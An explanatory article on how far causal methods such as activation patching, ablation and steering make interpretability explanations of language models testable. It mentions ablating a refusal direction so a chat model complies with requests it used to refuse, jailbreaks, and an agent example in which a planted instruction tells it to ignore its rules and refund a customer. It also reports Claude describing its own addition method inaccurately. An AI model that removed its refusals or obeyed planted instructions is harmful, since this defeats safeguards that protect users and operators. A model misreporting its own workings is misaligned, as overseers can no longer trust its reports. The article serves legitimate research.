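# Whether counterfactual and causal methods make explanations of neural network behaviour verifiable

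## Explanations, correlations and interventions in a neural network

Interpretability is the study of why neural networks behave as they do. With causal and counterfactual methods, researchers test an explanation by experiment. They change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. With other methods, they look for correlations between a network's internal activity and its output. Many researchers hold that the experimental methods yield explanations other people can verify, and that the correlational methods do so to a lesser degree or not at all. How far this is true depends on what the explanation claims, what the experiment changes, and what "verify" means. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents.

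### From text to logits, and back to text

A language model continues a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons, units that each compute a single number. Heads and MLP add their results to a running sum at every position, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the sum after layer i is

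r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a is the output of the attention heads, m is the output of the MLP, and r⁽⁰⁾ is the embedding. An activation is any such list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers with 8 heads each, and its residual stream holds 2,048 numbers at every position.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The draw often excludes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling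 keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to p. Each drawn token becomes part of the next input, so every next-token distribution depends on the prompt and all the response tokens so far, as *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) notes. A researcher can therefore read the logits directly to study a single word, but has to sample many responses and count the results to study a whole response.

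Researchers studying single-word predictions most often use subject-verb agreement. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, so "The key to the cabinet" continues with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The rule is exact, but the noun nearest the verb can mislead. *Under the Hood* (2018) calls a noun an attractor when it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number to the subject, as "cabinet" does after "keys". Researchers measure the model's preference between the two verbs with the logit difference, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Because the softmax divides both words' exponentiated logits by the same total, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It also registers effects that weaken the preference for the correct verb without reversing it.

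In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in pythia-1b on 192 pairs of such sentences. In 94.8% of pairs, the fully trained model gave the right verb the higher probability in both sentences. The average log ratio was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the right verb.

### What an explanation claims

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they can write out every weight and activation. That record accounts for the output completely but gives a person no understanding of it. An explanation has to identify a few things the behaviour depends on, in terms a person can follow. Researchers look for these things in four places.

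Some explanations concern the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines an error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user's script contained a function randomNum(max, min), and the model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The code actually returns values from 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names caused the error. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 sampled responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the neutral names a and b. Such an explanation does not describe the network's inner workings, and Karvonen and colleagues make no claim about them.

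Other explanations concern a component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names. The right continuation is the other name, and the paper attributes the last step to a group of "name mover" heads that copy this name to the output. These heads belong to a larger circuit, a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. The study also found backup heads that take over the copying when experimenters disable the regular ones, an early sign that removing a part and watching the output can mislead.

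An explanation may also name an algorithm. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, proposed that language models add three-digit numbers one digit position at a time, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They tested this by replacing the activations of the "units" neurons in a model computing 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the proposal is right, only the last digit should change, and the model should answer 573. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, swapping the units neurons produced the predicted number for 51% of the problem pairs, far more than would be expected by chance but well below what a full explanation would predict.

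Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different way of splitting up addition in the company's model Claude, where one path approximates the sum and another computes its last digit. When a user asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account of its own working is thus one more proposed algorithm, and in this case it did not match the mechanism the researchers found.

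The remaining kind of explanation attributes an outcome to a step in an agent's run. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls outside tools. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and refund the customer in full. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The call to the refund tool only carried out the decision made in the step before, though someone who reads the log will be inclined to blame the call. Each step is a random draw, so running the agent again from the same point may end differently. A claim that a step mattered is therefore a claim about how often the outcome would have changed if that step had been different.

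Explanations of different kinds can both be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, Pythia-1b may produce "are" both because the prompt contains "keys" and because a particular attention head moved the information that the noun is plural to the end of the sentence.

### Reading activations and changing them

Correlational methods observe a network without changing it. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To study agreement, the researcher collects activations from many sentences, marks each as singular or plural, and fits a formula that takes a new activation and returns the probability that it is singular. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, and could read the number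 of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer. They warned that a probe may find a "spurious" encoding, one that is present in the activations but plays no part in the model's predictions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise cautions that a probe gives an upper bound on the information that the model could use.

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each position when it moves information. On "The keys to the cabinet", a map might show a head that draws mostly on "keys" where the verb is due. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) first finds the heads that matter for agreement by intervention, and only then uses their attention patterns to describe where they take their information from.

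A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A person, or often another language model, then labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), some of the features for subject-verb agreement respond in early layers to whether the subject is singular or plural, and others in later layers are active on anything that predicts a particular verb form. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grant in *Position* that such a label can predict when a feature will be active on new text, but add that this does not confirm what the feature causes.

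Interventional methods change part of the input or the network's internal state and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They test causal claims more strongly than correlational methods do, because a property can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. Joshi and colleagues place probes one rung below patching and ablation on Pearl's ladder, which ranks causal questions by the evidence they need. The simplest intervention is a prompt edit. For example, a researcher changes "key" to "keys", leaves every other word in place and compares the logit difference before and after. This requires no access to the network's internals.

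In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", saves the activation of one head, and substitutes it for the same head's activation in a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the head's activation affects which verb the model predicts.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Researchers can also remove a single piece of information. Lasri and colleagues deleted from BERT's activations the directions their probes used to detect grammatical number, and repeated this until no probe of that kind could detect it. BERT then did worse at number agreement, which is evidence that it had been using at least some of the information the probes had found.

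Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to push the model's behaviour one way. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that adding a direction for subject number, taken from English sentences, to the output of one attention head in Gemma 2B switched Spanish verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023), an intervention on BERT's encoding of number changed the model's verbs from 91% correct to as much as 85% incorrect.

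### Testable, supported, identified

People who call an explanation verifiable may mean that it is testable, supported or identified. An explanation is testable if an experiment could contradict it. "The network understands grammar" is not testable until someone states which result would count against it. An explanation is supported if it has passed such experiments, and identified if the evidence shows that no other explanation would have led to the same results.

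One explanation of subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b is that the attention head L13 H7 (head 7 in layer 13) carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. If so, interfering with this head should disturb the model's choice of verb, which can be tested. Yao and colleagues ran two such experiments. Replacing the head's output with its average cut the log ratio in favour of the right verb from 3.48 to 1.15, a loss of 67%. Replacing it with the head's output from the sentence of opposite number lowered the ratio to −1.25, making the wrong verb more probable. Changing the noun itself would have lowered it to −3.48, so swapping the head's output achieved 68% of the full effect. The claim is now well supported, because either effect could have been near zero, and the claim would then have failed.

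These experiments do not establish that the head carries the number of the subject. In every sentence built like "The key to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so a head that carried the number of the first noun, regardless of grammar, would have given exactly the same results. Only sentences in which another noun comes before the subject could distinguish the two hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart an equivalence class. Tests on one type of sentence can confirm that the true hypothesis belongs to such a class, but they cannot show which member it is.

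Another head, L15 H2, also carries some of the signal. When Yao and colleagues combined L13 H7 with 18 neurons, the two percentages rose to 78 and 83, but the researchers still do not regard this circuit as the complete mechanism. The model's grammatical accuracy alone could not have identified the right head. At step 2,000, early in training, pythia-1b already handled 99.0% of the pairs correctly, but two other heads carried nearly all of the signal then.

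Even the choice of which parts of a network to use in an explanation can remain unsettled. Arora and colleagues looked for agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B twice, once using neurons and once using the features of sparse autoencoders. With a good selection method, both approaches gave circuits of similar size that preserved the behaviour about equally well when the researchers ablated everything else. They prefer neurons, but partly for reasons beyond these results. For example, an autoencoder only approximates the activations it rewrites.

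More thorough testing does not always narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found many different circuits inside it that computed XOR without error, and several valid interpretations of the neurons in a given circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, two different ones matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A programmer who wants to stop Gemma from misreading a function needs only an explanation that predicts what renaming the parameters will do, and Méloux and colleagues accept that some people may want explanations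 only for prediction or control. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs must rule out the rivals, and a full-sized language model has far too many possible circuits for anyone to list.

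## Why an intervention tests more than a correlation

The case for testing explanations by experiment is a short argument:

1. If a part of a network causes a behaviour, then changing that part and letting the rest of the computation run as usual should change the behaviour in the way the explanation predicts.
2. A researcher who has the network's weights can run it again on the same input with any internal value set to any number.
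3. The researcher can therefore make the change and compare the result with the prediction. If the two disagree, the explanation is wrong.

Causal explanations of neural networks are testable because researchers have a degree of control over networks that few other sciences have over what they study. Geiger and colleagues compare a network with the weather, a brain or an economy, which also have many connected parts with complicated joint effects. A meteorologist cannot raise the air pressure over one town, hold everything else fixed and replay the week, but a researcher can do the exact equivalent with a network. A function called a mechanism computes each value in the network from other values. A hard intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged, so any difference between the runs with and without it results from that replacement. Geiger and colleagues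 conclude that researchers can hold claims about a network's structure to the strictest standard of experimental falsification.

This exactness applies to individual activations inside the network. An explanation usually concerns something like whether the subject is singular or plural, and the researcher must first propose which activations carry that information. If the experiment fails, the proposal may be wrong, and the model may still use the information elsewhere. Researchers without access to a company's private model weights cannot change the model's activations and can only change the prompt.

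### A unit that predicts the output and does nothing

A toy network shows what the intervention adds. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1 equally often. The two inputs are equal in 95% of the data. The output y copies x₁. A unit h copies x₂, but nothing later in the network uses h.

Someone who records only h and y will find that they agree 95% of the time, and may well conclude that h decides the output. Setting h by hand gives a different picture:

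| Value of h | How often y = 1 when h happens to have this value | How often y = 1 when a researcher sets h to this value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 5% | 50% |

In the notation of causal inference, P(y = 1 | h = 1) is 0.95 but P(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) is 0.5, the same as with no intervention. Setting h does not change the output for any of the four possible inputs, while flipping x₁ changes it for all of them.

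A more careful observer could have avoided the mistake here by also recording x₁, because y always follows x₁ in the 5% of cases where the inputs differ. But if the two inputs were equal in all of the data, x₁, x₂, h and y would all be equal in every record. A second network, in which y copies h, would then produce exactly the same records, so no amount of observation could tell the two networks apart. A single intervention would distinguish them, because setting h to 0 on the input (1, 1) leaves the output of the first network at 1 and changes the output of the second to 0.

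### Information that a network holds but does not use

Trained networks can also hold information that plays no part in their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they used only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the classification. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on equally large samples of mixed tense, the probes' accuracy was 80 to 83%. Much of the information seems to have come from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on another task. When the embeddings started out random instead, the probes' accuracy fell to 60–63%.

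*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether a network uses a property, by deleting the property from a trained network and measuring what the network could no longer do. The researchers repeatedly removed probe directions from the last layer of BERT, just before the model predicts words. Lasri and colleagues later used the same method for grammatical number. Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. As a control, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

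| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
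| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet deleting that information from BERT did not reduce its accuracy. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, which is good evidence that the model was using part-of-speech information. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much as deleting the relations did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

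The finding about phrase boundaries also does not show that BERT never uses them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last one. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

### Pushing along the direction a probe has found

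In several studies from 2026, steering a model's activations along the direction that a probe used to predict the model's mistakes mostly failed to correct them.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle in which the model writes out its search, including dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct solution than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's reasoning did not consistently improve when they steered it along the probes' directions, along the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect solutions, or along directions optimised specifically to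 make correct answers more likely. Because even the optimised directions failed, it is harder to attribute the result to slightly inaccurate probe directions. The model is tiny and was trained on one puzzle, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

The strength of the intervention also matters. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the true answer, a single bit, without errors, but steering along the same direction produced no orderly change in how often the model answered truthfully. The largest intervention was 8.6% of the activation's typical size, and a stronger one might have had an effect.

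Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, made larger changes, of around 17%. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering, including along the probe's direction, and none reliably raised the model's score on 1,273 test questions. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the failure.

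Unlike the unit h, the activations Liu steered did affect the model's answers. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38 and 56% of the answers but did not improve them. Erasing the direction that separates these errors from correct answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu offers two explanations, and the data are not enough to decide between them. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs to answer the questions, or it may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. The failed steering therefore refutes the claim that pushing along this direction corrects the errors, but not the claim that the direction affects the answers.

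*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) is a more striking case. Basu, Patel and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, to pick out patients who needed urgent care. The model caught 65 of 144 hazards, while probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. This evidence is less direct because the researchers steered along the difference between caught and missed hazards, which is only moderately aligned with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases. They also found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards changed no detections.

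The probe's near-perfect score may partly reflect writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that identified only each text's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 on this collection.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines why probing and steering can give different results. It splits a true/false probe into sparse autoencoder features and ablates different groups of them. The features that align best with the probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers. Adding information about how the features activate helps find more of the ones that drive the answers, but confirming them still requires ablation.

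The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, directions that make a model perform a particular task when added to its activations. Some worked more than 90% of the time even though the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into scores for words, gave only incoherent words for them. Researchers would have missed these vectors if they had discarded every direction the logit lens couldn't read.

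### Predictions definite enough to fail

An experiment does little to test an explanation that makes no prediction about the result. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised researchers for relying too much on intuition, and especially on attractive pictures. Their main examples were heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network, and explanations based on single neurons. Some of the heat maps hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones. One well-known neuron tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when other researchers ablated it, the network still judged sentiment almost as well.

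Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis in stages, using neurons that respond to one particular feature, such as curves:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" cannot fail, because nobody has said what "foundation" means. (A DNN is a deep neural network.)
- The prediction that such neurons exist can fail, but they might exist without doing anything.
- The prediction that ablating them lowers the network's accuracy concerns a cause, and names the experiment.
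- The strongest version predicts that ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival: if the network represents curves across many neurons, then removing that shared direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The final version is better because it specifies where the damage should appear, how large it should be, and which result would favour the other hypothesis. But ablation only shows what happens when a trained network loses a neuron it depends on, not whether the network needed to develop such neurons. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos had to train new networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that these worked about as well as networks trained without it, or sometimes better.

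Six years later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) took up this demand in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They agree that causal methods come closer to meeting it than heat maps do, but argue that current causal interpretations often fall short in three ways. They are often non-specific, since intervening on a supposed feature changes several behaviours at once. They are inconsistent when the same intervention works on one input and fails on a similar one. For example, a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. And they are underdetermined when several features seem to control the same behaviour and the evidence does not show which is the real mechanism.

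The meaning of a single feature can also be underdetermined. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or to men, which would mean it is translating correctly. As with the attention head in pythia-1b that might track the subject or just the first noun, intervening on the neuron in such text cannot show which. Researchers would need to test it on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

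These criticisms don't refute the opening argument, but they show how much its first step assumes. Someone who claims that a feature "represents refusal" may not specify which prompts the intervention should affect, by how much, and what it should leave unchanged. They can then count almost any change in the output as support, including changes like those in Liu's experiment, where many answers changed and few improved. Lee and colleagues ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects, and criteria for success and failure. They do not rate interventions as more rigorous on every criterion. Of the four families of methods they rate, only probing receives an unqualified pass for reproducibility, although they are unsure whether its claims are falsifiable.

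### When a correlation is enough

Correlational claims can fail too. Anyone can test the claim that a probe can read a property from a certain layer by trying the probe on new data. Liu also trained a probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.716 on held-out examples from the original data to 0.610 on a separate test set, which had a different share of correct answers and less random sampling.

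*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, separates three levels of success. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new examples of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without retraining, after a researcher has deliberately changed the inputs. It is steerable if shifting the activation until the probe gives a new reading makes the model behave as though the input had changed. Many accidental correlations would fail the test for strong decodability. But in the toy network, h follows x₂ however a researcher changes the inputs, so a probe that reads x₂ from h would pass even though the network does not use h for anything.

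A correlation is enough for some purposes. Liu's probe could help users decide which of the model's answers to trust, even though it could not help correct them. When Liu discarded the 40% of test answers in which the probe had least confidence, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. This use doesn't require knowing whether the activations the probe reads cause the errors or merely accompany them, but it does require the correlation to last. In the toy network, h is a good monitor of the output while the two inputs agree 95% of the time. If they agree only half the time in a new setting, h becomes worthless as a monitor, with no change inside the network to alert users.

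Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a more general version of this practical attitude, which Joshi and colleagues call the pragmatic view. Nanda and colleagues propose that researchers choose proxy tasks whose solution would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by measured results on those tasks. Someone who wants to detect dishonest models, for example, might compare methods by how many known lies each one catches. They would give little weight to how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations or how convincing its labels sound. On this view, a probe that catches more lies is the better tool, even if no one has shown what it responds to.

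Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did worse when the data changed. In the toy network, if x₁ and x₂ agree throughout the proxy data, a monitor that reads h and one that reads x₁ will both get perfect scores, but only one will keep working when x₁ and x₂ differ.

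A pragmatist could reply by adding test cases in which the inputs differ, so that the scores distinguish the two monitors without any intervention on h. This works when researchers can foresee how the new setting will differ from the old one, but with a large language model they often cannot. Causal experiments have the same difficulty, because an intervention tried on one set of prompts may have a different effect on others, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. They claim that the causal approach still has an advantage because it makes researchers state the assumptions behind a result. Researchers then know which assumptions to check before relying on the result, and what kind of failure to expect if one is false.

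## Stating a causal claim and its assumptions

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb, and researchers have searched for the part of the network responsible. Suppose a researcher removes a direction from one layer's activations, and the model then complies with requests it used to refuse. Calling that direction "the refusal mechanism" does not specify what counts as a refusal, which requests the claim covers, or whether removing a different direction would work just as well.

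Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it without error. They also want them to name the interventions allowed and the rival explanations that the evidence leaves standing. With invented numbers, a testable version of the refusal claim could look like this:

- The variables are h and y. h is the part of the activation that lies along the direction, at layer 12 and the last token of the prompt. y is 1 if the response declines to help and 0 if it does not, according to a written rule.
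- The estimand is τ = E[p(y = 1 | x) − p(y = 1 | do(h := h̃), x)], the average fall in the probability of refusal when the researcher sets h to h̃. The average runs over prompts x.
- The only permitted intervention is to set h to its average value on harmless requests.
- The population is single English requests for dangerous help, in the model's chat format.
- The claim fails if refusals fall by less than 30 percentage points, or if changes of the same size along random directions lower them by as much.

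These choices affect the result. Some responses open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway, so the written rule must specify whether these count as refusals. The population matters because an effect found in one kind of text may not carry over to another. Passing the test supports the claim for this population and this intervention. It does not establish whether h is necessary or sufficient for refusal, since the model might refuse without h or comply for some other reason.

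### Refusal on Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues take refusal through all three rungs of the ladder, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Association: do the activations predict refusal? The formula is p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If it holds, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there.
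2. Intervention: does changing the activations change refusal? Here the researcher compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). A difference justifies saying that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not justify calling h *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the same effect on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
3. Counterfactual: the model complied with one particular jailbreak x₀, so what change to its activations would have made it refuse? The researcher looks for a value h̃ such that y_{h←h̃}(x₀) = 1, where the subscript means "if h had been h̃". An answer covers this one run and says nothing about other prompts.

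Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on the next. For example, h could predict refusal even if setting it changed nothing, like the unit in the toy network that tracked the output without affecting it. In causal inference terms, the rung-one evidence does not identify the rung-two estimand, because it is compatible with both a zero effect and a large effect.

The step from the second rung to the third is easier to miss. The estimand τ is an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. If the intervention turned ten refusals into compliance and ten other compliant responses into refusals, τ would be zero even though twenty outcomes had changed. The second rung may therefore be enough for a researcher who wants to lower the rate of successful jailbreaks, but explaining why one jailbreak succeeded requires the third.

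### What each method takes for granted

Even a result on the right rung can have several explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists assumptions that must hold before the usual experiments single out a mechanism. It covers four families of methods, including causal abstraction, in which a researcher matches parts of a network to the variables of a simple algorithm and checks that the network and the algorithm respond alike to matching interventions. The right-hand column gives an observation that would contradict each assumption.

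| Method | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Circuit completeness: the patched components include every path behind the behaviour | The behaviour survives when all of them are ablated |
| Activation patching | Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not wake up paths that are normally dormant | The effect runs through a component that does nothing in ordinary runs |
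| Activation patching | Metric sufficiency: the score reflects the behaviour of interest | "Sorry" becomes less likely as the first word, but the full responses still refuse |
| Sparse autoencoder | Basis recoverability: the features are the network's own units | An autoencoder of another size learns different features |
| Sparse autoencoder | Atomicity: no feature consists of simpler ones | A second autoencoder rewrites the feature as a combination of others |
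| Sparse autoencoder | Monosemanticity: each feature stands for one concept | A "refusal" feature is also active on recipes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Feature completeness: the features include everything that matters causally | The behaviour depends on the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce |
| Causal abstraction | Alignment faithfulness: the match between network and algorithm holds under intervention | New interventions give outputs that the algorithm does not predict |
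| Causal abstraction | Optimisation validity: the search finds a real match | The same search does equally well on a network with random weights |
| Probing with ablation | Causal locality: the information sits in a few neurons or a small subspace | Ablating the small subspace does nothing, but ablating a larger one removes the behaviour |
| Probing with ablation | Intervention completeness: the ablation removes all of the information | A new probe can still read the property |
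| Probing with ablation | Behavioural sufficiency: the change in behaviour reflects the concept | Removing random directions does as much damage |

Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features of the larger one broke down into combinations of others. Earlier papers had attributed behaviour to single features without stating the assumptions that an autoencoder's set of features was complete and that its features could not be broken down further.

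Lin and Liu argue that "validation is not identification". A large patching effect shows that the output changed, but the researcher still needs a reason to think that the change is evidence for this mechanism and no other. This distinction is sound for claims about mechanisms, but has less force against a narrow claim about an effect. To claim that setting h to h̃ lowers refusals by 30 points on a given population, a researcher needs an adequate measure of refusal and a fair sample of prompts, but not a complete circuit or atomic features. Interpretability researchers assign the treatment themselves, whereas economists seldom do and so have to argue at length that nothing else explains the difference between people who did and did not receive it. The assumptions in the table become necessary when the researcher moves from claiming that a change has a particular effect to claiming that a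 particular mechanism is how the model produces the behaviour.

### Can anyone verify a counterfactual?

In one abstract of their paper, Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In the abstract listed by ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, they say more mildly that such claims are "often unverifiable in current studies". The two abstracts also define counterfactuals differently, one as the output for the same prompt under an intervention nobody carried out, and the other as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples.

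The claim looks odd under the first definition, because anyone with a network's weights can rerun the network on the same prompt with one activation changed.

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals shows where the difficulty lies. It requires a structural causal model, a set of variables each computed by a stated function of its causes and of background noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, write this as Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ are the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ is its noise. The procedure has three steps:

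1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the noise in this particular case.
2. Action: change the variable in question.
3. Prediction: run the model forward with the inferred noise held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues apply these steps to a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have produced if its layer-5 activation had come from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching carries out the second step but lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

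For raw activations this seems too strict. The logits depend only on the prompt and the weights, and the researcher knows both, so there is no noise to infer. The network's code is the structural model, and running it with the replaced activation gives the exact logits and shows whether "Rome" now has the highest score. Joshi and colleagues describe the question of when activation patching coincides with a true counterfactual as open. It clearly does for a single pass through a network with known weights on a known prompt.

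*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects in a footnote that structural causal models require noise, whereas neural networks compute deterministically. Whether such models require noise depends on the definition. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, follow Geiger and colleagues in using deterministic structural causal models, which have variables and functions but no noise.

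### When the variable is a concept

Joshi and colleagues have a much stronger case on questions such as "If the model had been honest here, would it have admitted its mistake?" The researcher can still run the network with any activation, but must first decide which activations count as honest.

Researchers usually decide what a direction represents by using a contrast set, which contains examples with and without a property. If the honest texts in the set are formal and the dishonest ones casual, a direction that separates the two groups could represent honesty or formality. Moving the activation along that direction gives a reproducible output, but that output may show what a more formal model would have written. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the label as dependent on both the feature and the contrast set. Controlled supervision would mean adding casual honest texts and formal dishonest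 ones, so that honesty and formality no longer vary together.

A researcher may tie the concept to a group of features, but another team studying the same network may have learned different features, and an intervention may not mean the same thing in both sets. Zaghw and colleagues prove which changes of representation always preserve the correspondence between interventions. A researcher may rewrite the numbers within each concept's group in any reversible way, and may move them to new positions, as long as they update the record of which numbers belong to which concept. Any other change breaks the correspondence for at least one possible set of concepts.

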